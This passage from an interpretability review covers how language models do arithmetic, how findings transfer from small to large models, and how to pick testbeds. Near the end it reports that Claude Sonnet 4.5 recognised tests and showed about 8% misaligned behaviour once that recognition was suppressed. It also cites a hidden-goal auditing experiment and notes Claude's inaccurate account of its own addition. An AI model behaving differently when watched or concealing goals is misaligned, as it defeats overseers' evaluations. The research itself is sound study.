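Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers below 100, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. The residual stream at a number $a$ seemed to combine a straight line for its size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase that rises as it turns. The full version has one line and four circles:

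$$h_a\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\right]^\top,$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix that places these nine quantities in the residual stream.

To test whether the helix affects GPT-J's answer, the researchers gave the model a sum with a different first number, $a'+b$. They replaced the activations at $a'$ with the fitted helix for $a$ and measured how much the logit of $a+b$ rose. The table compares this with patching in the real activations for $a$, and with two other approximations that use the same number of quantities. One keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most, and the other fits powers of $a$.

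| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine main directions | Powers of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix keeps 86% of the effect of the real activations. Removing it from the residual stream harms addition about as much as removing the activations. On the last three tasks, the nine main directions do better than the helix, so GPT-J probably stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

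Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the MLP neurons are enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the test prompts. The researchers modelled the inputs to these neurons as waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

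Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that would distinguish it from other methods, which turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. The Pizza also produces the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, scaled by a factor that depends on $a-b$, so finding a helix for the sum doesn't show which algorithm produced it. They accept that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also has less influence in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

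### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied what individual neurons do in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. Each of these neurons adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", a term others have used for the local rules in Othello-GPT.

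For each arithmetic operation, the researchers compared the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers with a list of rule types. A neuron matched a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. Removing the neurons for several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy much more.

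Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, so the models' mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less in total. Either their rules had gaps or their effect on the correct answer was too weak.

In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, and removing them ruined accuracy at every checkpoint the researchers tested. Unlike in the modular-addition toy model, where rotation replaces memorisation, they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. But their earliest checkpoint was at step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed a short-lived earlier method.

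Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. They acknowledge that people chose the rule types, which may not be the natural units of the model's computation.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They used a transcoder that spans several layers and tracked how its features influence the answer. The features form two parallel paths. One combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to produce "a sum near 92". The other combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to produce "a sum that ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

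When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced paths contain no such procedure, so the explanation wasn't a reliable guide to the computation.

Claude evidently reuses its feature for adding 6 and 9 in very different settings, even where the text contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature activates when a period starts at minute 6 and should end at minute 45, because earlier periods lasted about 39 minutes. It also activates in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

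Using different tools, Zhou and colleagues found the same division between size and last digit in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. But the tracing method largely leaves out how attention patterns arise, so it can't show whether attention and MLPs divide the computation in Claude as they do in GPT-2 XL.

### How far the accounts conflict

The waves and the rules can be two descriptions of the same neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each neuron before its nonlinear function, whereas Nikankin and colleagues looked at its output afterwards. Suppose a neuron receives

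$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-8)}{10}-0.9,\qquad s=a+b.$$

The neuron's input is a wave of period 10 in the sum. The input is 0.1 when the sum ends in 8, −0.09 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower for any other digit. If the neuron sets negative inputs to zero, it activates only for sums that end in 8. With a longer wave, the same cutoff makes the neuron activate only for sums in a certain range.

The studies therefore mostly agree about how the models represent numbers, and many neurons that read such a code would look like separate rules. They disagree about whether those neurons together carry out one general procedure. The Clock rotates every pair of numbers in the same way. Claude's path to the last digit looks more like an addition table, because the feature for 6 and 9 is separate from the features for other pairs of digits. A table of 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, could also produce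 a periodic code for the sum without any trigonometric identity. Such a table could fill the gap in the account of GPT-J, but nobody has shown that GPT-J uses one. Transcoders are also trained to find features that are rarely active, so they might split a smooth computation into separate entries.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that compact, general mechanisms coexist with heuristics in language models. If a single model uses both, that would explain why each team found evidence for its own account.

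*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides the most direct comparison with the toy, because it tests Llama-3.1-8B on hours, days and months, which wrap round. Even on these modular tasks, Llama takes two steps where the toy takes one. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A Clock on a 12-month dial would go straight to February. The researchers traced Llama's addition to a sparse set of 28 neurons, which the model reuses for all three kinds of question. The researchers caution that other models may work differently.

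*Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel et al. found separate addition circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Wen et al. attribute the typical off-by-one errors in ten-digit sums to noise that pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary. Addition modulo 113 on single tokens has no carrying between digits, so studying it couldn't have revealed either mechanism.

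### Whether researchers found circles because they expected them

The toy network clearly influenced Kantamneni and Tegmark's search. They took the Clock from Nanda and colleagues as their hypothesis, and they included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence.

Two comparisons show that these tests could have failed. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in shuffled order, patching it in had no useful effect. Zhou and colleagues found no prominent short-period waves in a network with the same architecture that they trained from scratch on the same addition problems. The periodic code is therefore a real property of the pretrained models. The evidence that these models compute sums with the Clock algorithm is much weaker, because it lacks the decisive step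 and the rival algorithms predict many of the same observations.

The wrong method of analysis can also hide a simple algorithm. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which made their method look complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from ordering the numbers as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 4, which are the third and fourth powers, a network can add 3 and 4 to get 7. The powers repeat after six steps, so the seventh is the same as the first, and the answer is 3. When the numbers are ordered by these powers, only a few frequencies stand out, and the networks turn out to multiply by adding on a circle. Language models may likewise contain simple arithmetic methods that researchers would miss if they looked only for waves in base 10 or for rules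 from a hand-picked list.

Like the toy model, language models represent numbers periodically, as positions on circles, but the details differ. The toy model's frequencies are unrelated to decimal digits, while language models favour periods of 2, 5 and 10 and also represent a number's size along a line. The causes may differ too. The toy model probably uses circles because modular addition wraps round, and language models because written digits repeat every ten numbers. *Convergent Evolution* found that models with similar number representations can use them in fundamentally different ways, so finding the same circles in a larger model doesn't imply that it uses the toy model's algorithm.

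## What carried over, and how to choose a testbed

Researchers have tried to transfer representations, circuits, methods and rankings of methods from small models to larger or less artificial ones. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is for each result, whether the transfer succeeded or failed.

| Starting model | Larger or ordinary model | What researchers hoped to transfer | Result | Evidence |
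|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Llama-2 and other pretrained language models | a linear representation of the world | holds for some facts, but nothing as complete as a board | moderate |
| Five-feature toy network | one-layer language model, Claude 3 Sonnet | superposition | probably occurs, but without the toy's neat geometry | indirect |
| One-layer language model | Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | SAEs as a method | find interpretable directions, but usually detect known concepts no better than linear probes | strong |
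| Chess and Othello models | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | ranking of SAE designs | only the standard design's last place carried over | weak |
| Sparse Transformer | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | ranking of SAE designs | the best design on Gemma did worse than a plainer one | weak |
| Weight-sparse code model | dense four-layer model | a feature for the type of quotation mark | editing it changed the dense model's prediction | preliminary |
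| Toy networks | language model with 67 million parameters | parameter decomposition | captures much of the model, but misses much late learning | moderate |
| Two-layer attention-only models | models with up to 13 billion parameters | induction heads | present, but in different layers | strong |
| Two-layer attention-only models | models with over 1 billion parameters | induction heads as the main source of in-context learning | fails for few-shot prompts | fairly strong |
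| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium, Pythia up to 2.8 billion | the indirect-object algorithm | main steps recur, individual heads change | strong in these families |
| GPT-2 small | Chinchilla (70 billion) | patching and related tools | worked for the last stage of the computation | moderate |
| GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | ranking of circuit-finding methods | order changed with model and task | moderate |
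| Modular-addition network | GPT-J, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and others | numbers as points on circles | holds, with periods that suit decimal digits | strong |
| Modular-addition network | the same models | the Clock algorithm | still open | weak |

Representations and broad mechanisms recur across models more often than exact components or complete algorithms. One likely reason is that language models of every size learn from text with the same regularities, such as decimal digits. Nothing similar determines which attention head does a particular job. As Trott points out, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so swapping two of them would leave the output unchanged.

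The pattern also partly reflects what is easy to test. A patching experiment can show that a model uses a representation, but researchers have to isolate every step to establish an algorithm. Researchers also mostly searched large models for mechanisms they already knew from small ones, so these comparisons provide little evidence about mechanisms that only large models have.

There are exceptions in both directions. A network with GPT-2 XL's architecture, trained only on addition, lacked the short waves found in the pretrained version. But some specific details did carry over. Induction heads appeared after roughly the same number of training tokens in two model families, and long lists misled dense code models just as researchers had predicted from a weight-sparse model's circuit.

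Rankings of methods have carried over least reliably. A method can rank first on a testbed because it suits the way features are distributed there, and features in a larger language model may be distributed differently from those of a crowded Othello board or the Sparse Transformer's neurons. Until someone has compared the two distributions, ranking first on the testbed predicts little about how the method will do on the larger model.

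### In what respect two models share a mechanism

Two models can have "the same mechanism" in several senses. Trott proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might hold for another. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, timing and connections even though the wiring varies between animals. Induction heads, for example, match across models on some axes but not on others.

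| Axis | What the two models have in common | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the components do the same job | yes, in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | they appear at a similar point in training | roughly, after 2 to 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | poorly |
| Relational | they connect to other components in the same way | mostly, though GPT-2 seems to have a second circuit |
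| Configurational | they occupy a similar region of weight or activation space | no clear evidence yet |

The positional entry is less favourable than Trott's assessment because the relative depth of induction heads changed a great deal between Olsson and colleagues' smallest and largest models. Trott cites Olsson and colleagues for the claim that these heads tend to occupy similar relative positions.

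Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and agreement on other axes as a reason for more confidence. A researcher also knows which checkpoints to search if two models agree in timing, and which layers to search if they agree in position.

Researchers will still need to generalise from one model to another even if automated tools can soon find circuits in every new model from scratch. Trott argues that they would need a vocabulary for describing how the results differ. Outside researchers also often can't get a frontier model's weights, so they can't run the tools on it and can only extrapolate from models they can access.

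Trott also suggests which mechanisms are likely to generalise. Induction heads work directly on sequences of tokens, and finding repetitions is an obvious way to predict the next token. Researchers didn't have to define the heads' function in terms of human concepts. The indirect-object circuit is a less promising candidate by this standard, because people chose the task and its grammar. Rai and colleagues' results fit this, since their repeated-sequence circuits transferred much more reliably than their indirect-object ones.

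### Testing for equivalence without an explanation

Trott's axes describe similarities between mechanisms that researchers have already found. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without working out what that algorithm is. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

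Their test starts by making a variant of model A. The researchers alter components outside A's circuit for the task, so the variant should still use A's algorithm. They then measure how well a linear map can convert the variant's activations into A's and back, and do the same for the variant and model B. If A and B use different algorithms, the variant should nearly always be closer to A. If they use the same one, it should be closer to B about as often. The researchers repeat this many times, starting from each model in turn. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which a variant is closer to the model it came from, the score is

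$$\text{Congruity}=1-|2p-1|.$$

It is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when $p$ is 1.

To check the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

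They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. A variant is closer to its own model 93.5% of the time at a score of 0.13, and 54% of the time at 0.92. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

This would save a lot of work, but their experiment doesn't quite show that it would. To make the variants, they relied on earlier studies of the same models to know which components were outside the circuit, so someone had already searched the larger model. The Pythia models' shared training text could also make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A useful control would be a task that two Pythia models are known to solve in different ways.

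Tigges and colleagues found the main steps of GPT-2's algorithm in Pythia, with differences in the details. The low score between families, 0.13, may reflect those differences. If so, two models can fail the test and still share the broad mechanism.

### Nanda's trade-off

Nanda describes every interpretability project as a trade-off between tractability and relevance to the end goal. A toy model is tractable because its task favors a clean algorithm and researchers know what the answer should be. But they can easily become absorbed in the puzzle and learn nothing about language models. Nanda counts his own work on grokking in modular addition as an example, calling it very fun but "just not very relevant to LLMs".

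Nanda offers two remedies. A researcher can start from a specific question about language models and choose a toy model that is a good proxy for it, or choose a small model that resembles language models in general and learn as much as possible about it. His example of the second is a model trained exactly like a large language model but with only one or two layers. He also bet that Othello-GPT would resemble language models in this general way. He didn't expect to find its circuits in GPT-3, but he hoped it would show how transformers learn circuits.

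The one- and two-layer models are the best justification for this approach, because they led researchers to a mechanism that also exists in models with billions of parameters. Othello-GPT has been more useful for a specific question, whether a representation that seemed non-linear was really linear. Nanda's verdict on grokking now looks a little harsh, because Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock as their hypothesis and found that language models place numbers on circles. The verdict still stands for the full Clock algorithm, which nobody has confirmed in a language model.

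Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later put more weight on relevance. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task (a measurable task on which success would be real evidence of progress) and trying the simplest methods first. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that it had learned too little from reconstruction and sparsity scores, because nobody knew how a given reconstruction error affected an SAE's usefulness.

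Its main example comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team treats Sonnet 4.5 as a testbed for studying future models.

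Researchers can also put a reference answer into a large model. In an experiment that Google DeepMind cites, one group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it. This avoids extrapolating from a small model to a large one, but an implanted goal may leave a clearer trace than one that a model acquires in ordinary training.

### The case for understanding small models completely

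*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between this pragmatic approach and an ambitious one that aims to understand neural networks fully, from the bottom up. Leo Gao (2025) argues for the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He says that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that a technique is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works. He proposes starting with small models, because studying a fully interpretable model like GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

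*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* compares small networks to Mendel's peas and to the mice used in cancer research. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but researchers can run controlled experiments on mice that they couldn't run first on people. By the same reasoning, interpretability researchers should first learn what a real explanation looks like in a small network, then ask which principles still hold in larger ones.

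The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to start smaller still. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* argues that ambitious researchers have spent too much effort partly understanding extremely complex models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC thinks the field isn't close to fully understanding even the *AlgZoo* networks.

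A commenter on Leo Gao's post doubts that the goal is achievable. A large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn even a partial answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of such structure. Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in OpenAI's weight-sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests.

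The modular-addition network gives some support to both sides. Its nearly complete explanation gave researchers a precise hypothesis about language models, but didn't settle which algorithm those models use. Complete explanations of small models are therefore valuable as a source of predictions, which researchers still have to test on the larger model. Even Nanda worried less about scaling up than about never getting really good at interpreting a four-layer model.

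### What makes a good testbed

A testbed needs a reference answer that doesn't come from the kind of method under test. The Othello board meets this condition, but the map from rules to neurons in Othello-GPT doesn't.

The model must also have learned its task. The early search for single squares used a poorly trained Othello network, which made it hard to tell at first whether the SAE was the problem. Measuring the model's accuracy before looking inside it takes little effort.

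A testbed should be close to the target in how many features are present at once and how varied the training data is. The style of the data may matter too, since the versions of Othello-GPT trained on random games and on expert games behave very differently.

One training run can't show whether a result depends on chance, and even several runs leave a lot of room. Suppose a mechanism fails to form in a share $r$ of runs. The probability that it forms in all $n$ runs of an experiment is

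$$(1-r)^n.$$

If the failure rate is $r=0.28$, the chance that all nine runs succeed is about 5%, so nine successes out of nine still leave open a failure rate of up to about 28%. Testing several model sizes is just as important, because it shows whether an effect grows or shrinks as models approach the target's size.

Every score needs a simple baseline and an untrained control for comparison, as linear probes and the untrained chess model showed for SAEs.

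Finally, researchers should write down what they expect to find in the larger model before they look. For example, Nanda reports that in the dispute over Othello-GPT, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had recorded a prediction that the non-linear probe was computing its answer from a simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, thought the representation really was non-linear. The linear result may seem obvious now, but this record shows that experts disagreed about it beforehand.

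The prediction should be hard to get right by luck. If seven SAE designs are compared, a random guess at the best one has a one-in-seven chance of being correct. Predicting the size of the gap as well makes a success more convincing.

### Choosing a testbed for a feature-finding method

Suppose a researcher has a new method for finding features in language models and could test it on Othello-GPT, the Sparse Transformer or Pythia-160M. A good testbed leaves room for a better method to show its advantage. One way to measure this is the share of the possible range that existing methods already cover:

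$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

For Othello-GPT, the floor is an SAE on an untrained network and the ceiling is a linear probe. For the Sparse Transformer, the floor is random directions and the ceiling is a perfect match with the true parts.

| Testbed and measure | Method | Floor | Score | Ceiling | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, board reconstruction | best SAE | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 96% |
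| Othello-GPT, coverage of single squares | best SAE | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 35% |
| Sparse Transformer, similarity to true parts | Matryoshka SAE | 0.24 | 0.365 | 1 | 16% |
| Sparse Transformer, similarity to true parts | TopK SAE | 0.24 | 0.465 | 1 | 30% |
| Sparse Transformer, similarity to true parts | transcoder | 0.24 | 0.709 | 1 | 62% |

Board reconstruction leaves almost no room for improvement. There is plenty of room on coverage, but a method could score poorly just because the board is crowded. Thirty moves into a game, 34 of the 128 features for "mine" and "yours" (27%) are present. In each layer of the Sparse Transformer, at most 8 of 8,192 neurons (0.1%) are active, which is much closer to how sparse features are usually thought to be in text. The Sparse Transformer also separates existing methods clearly, so it is the better testbed to start with.

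It shouldn't be the only test, because its training data is all children's stories and its true parts have a form that suits transcoders. Pythia-160M was trained on much more varied text, and ten training runs are available. It has no full list of features, so the researcher would have to use a substitute such as sparse probing, which gave very consistent scores in Chanin's audit. Dictionaries of random features can also do well on sparse probing, so the comparison must include such a dictionary and an ordinary linear probe.

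Before testing the new method on Gemma 2, the researcher could predict the margin by which it will beat a TopK SAE there. If the method works on Gemma 2 but misses that margin, it has transferred, but its ranking against the TopK SAE has not. Othello-GPT would be the better starting point for other aims, such as recovering a complete hidden state in which many features are present at once.

### Choosing a testbed for how a mechanism forms

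The modular-addition network takes little compute to train, but it can't show whether function-vector heads need induction heads to develop, because it has neither. It also trains on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, and its route from memorising to generalising may depend on that repetition. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times.

The Pythia suite fits better. Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, and at that stage there is a public checkpoint about every 1,000 steps, which is close enough to follow them. Induction heads appear much earlier, at around step 1,000, where the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. To see them form in detail, the researcher would have to repeat the first 3,000 of the 143,000 steps. For Pythia-160M this takes

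$$\frac{3{,}000}{143{,}000}\times 2.9\times10^{20}\approx 6\times10^{18}$$

operations, or about three hours on one H100 at the rate estimated for Grok 4's training.

Checkpoints can show only which heads form first. To test whether one kind depends on the other, a researcher has to remove induction heads during training, as Yin and Steinhardt propose, and continue past step 16,000. Training to step 20,000 would take about 20 chip-hours per run, so ten seeds with induction heads removed and ten with random heads removed would take about 400. The real figure would be higher, but many university groups could still run the experiment.

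The 160-million-parameter model isn't enough, because induction heads and function-vector heads differed clearly in their effect on few-shot learning only above a billion parameters. The extra Pythia seeds are available only up to 410 million parameters. A sensible plan is to use small models to measure how much the timing of function-vector heads varies by chance, then repeat the experiment once on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which needs about 43 times as much compute per run as the 160-million-parameter one. The researcher could predict beforehand that removing induction heads will delay function-vector heads by more than the largest difference between the control runs.

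### Signs that a testbed is too easy or too hard

A testbed is too easy if a crude baseline does almost perfectly on it, or if every sensible method does, as happened with circuit-finding methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

A testbed is probably too hard if even a method with access to the labels does badly, as with pinned chess pieces. It is also too hard if the model can't do the task, as with GPT-2 small on most of the *MIB* benchmark, because there may be no working circuit to find.

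The chess property "can give check" is a much better test. Linear probes read it well but SAEs lose most of it, so a better method could score noticeably higher than SAEs.

How hard a testbed should be also depends on the aim. Othello-GPT is too easy for comparing good probes, since linear probes already recover the board state almost perfectly. But fully explaining how the network computes the board state is still very hard.
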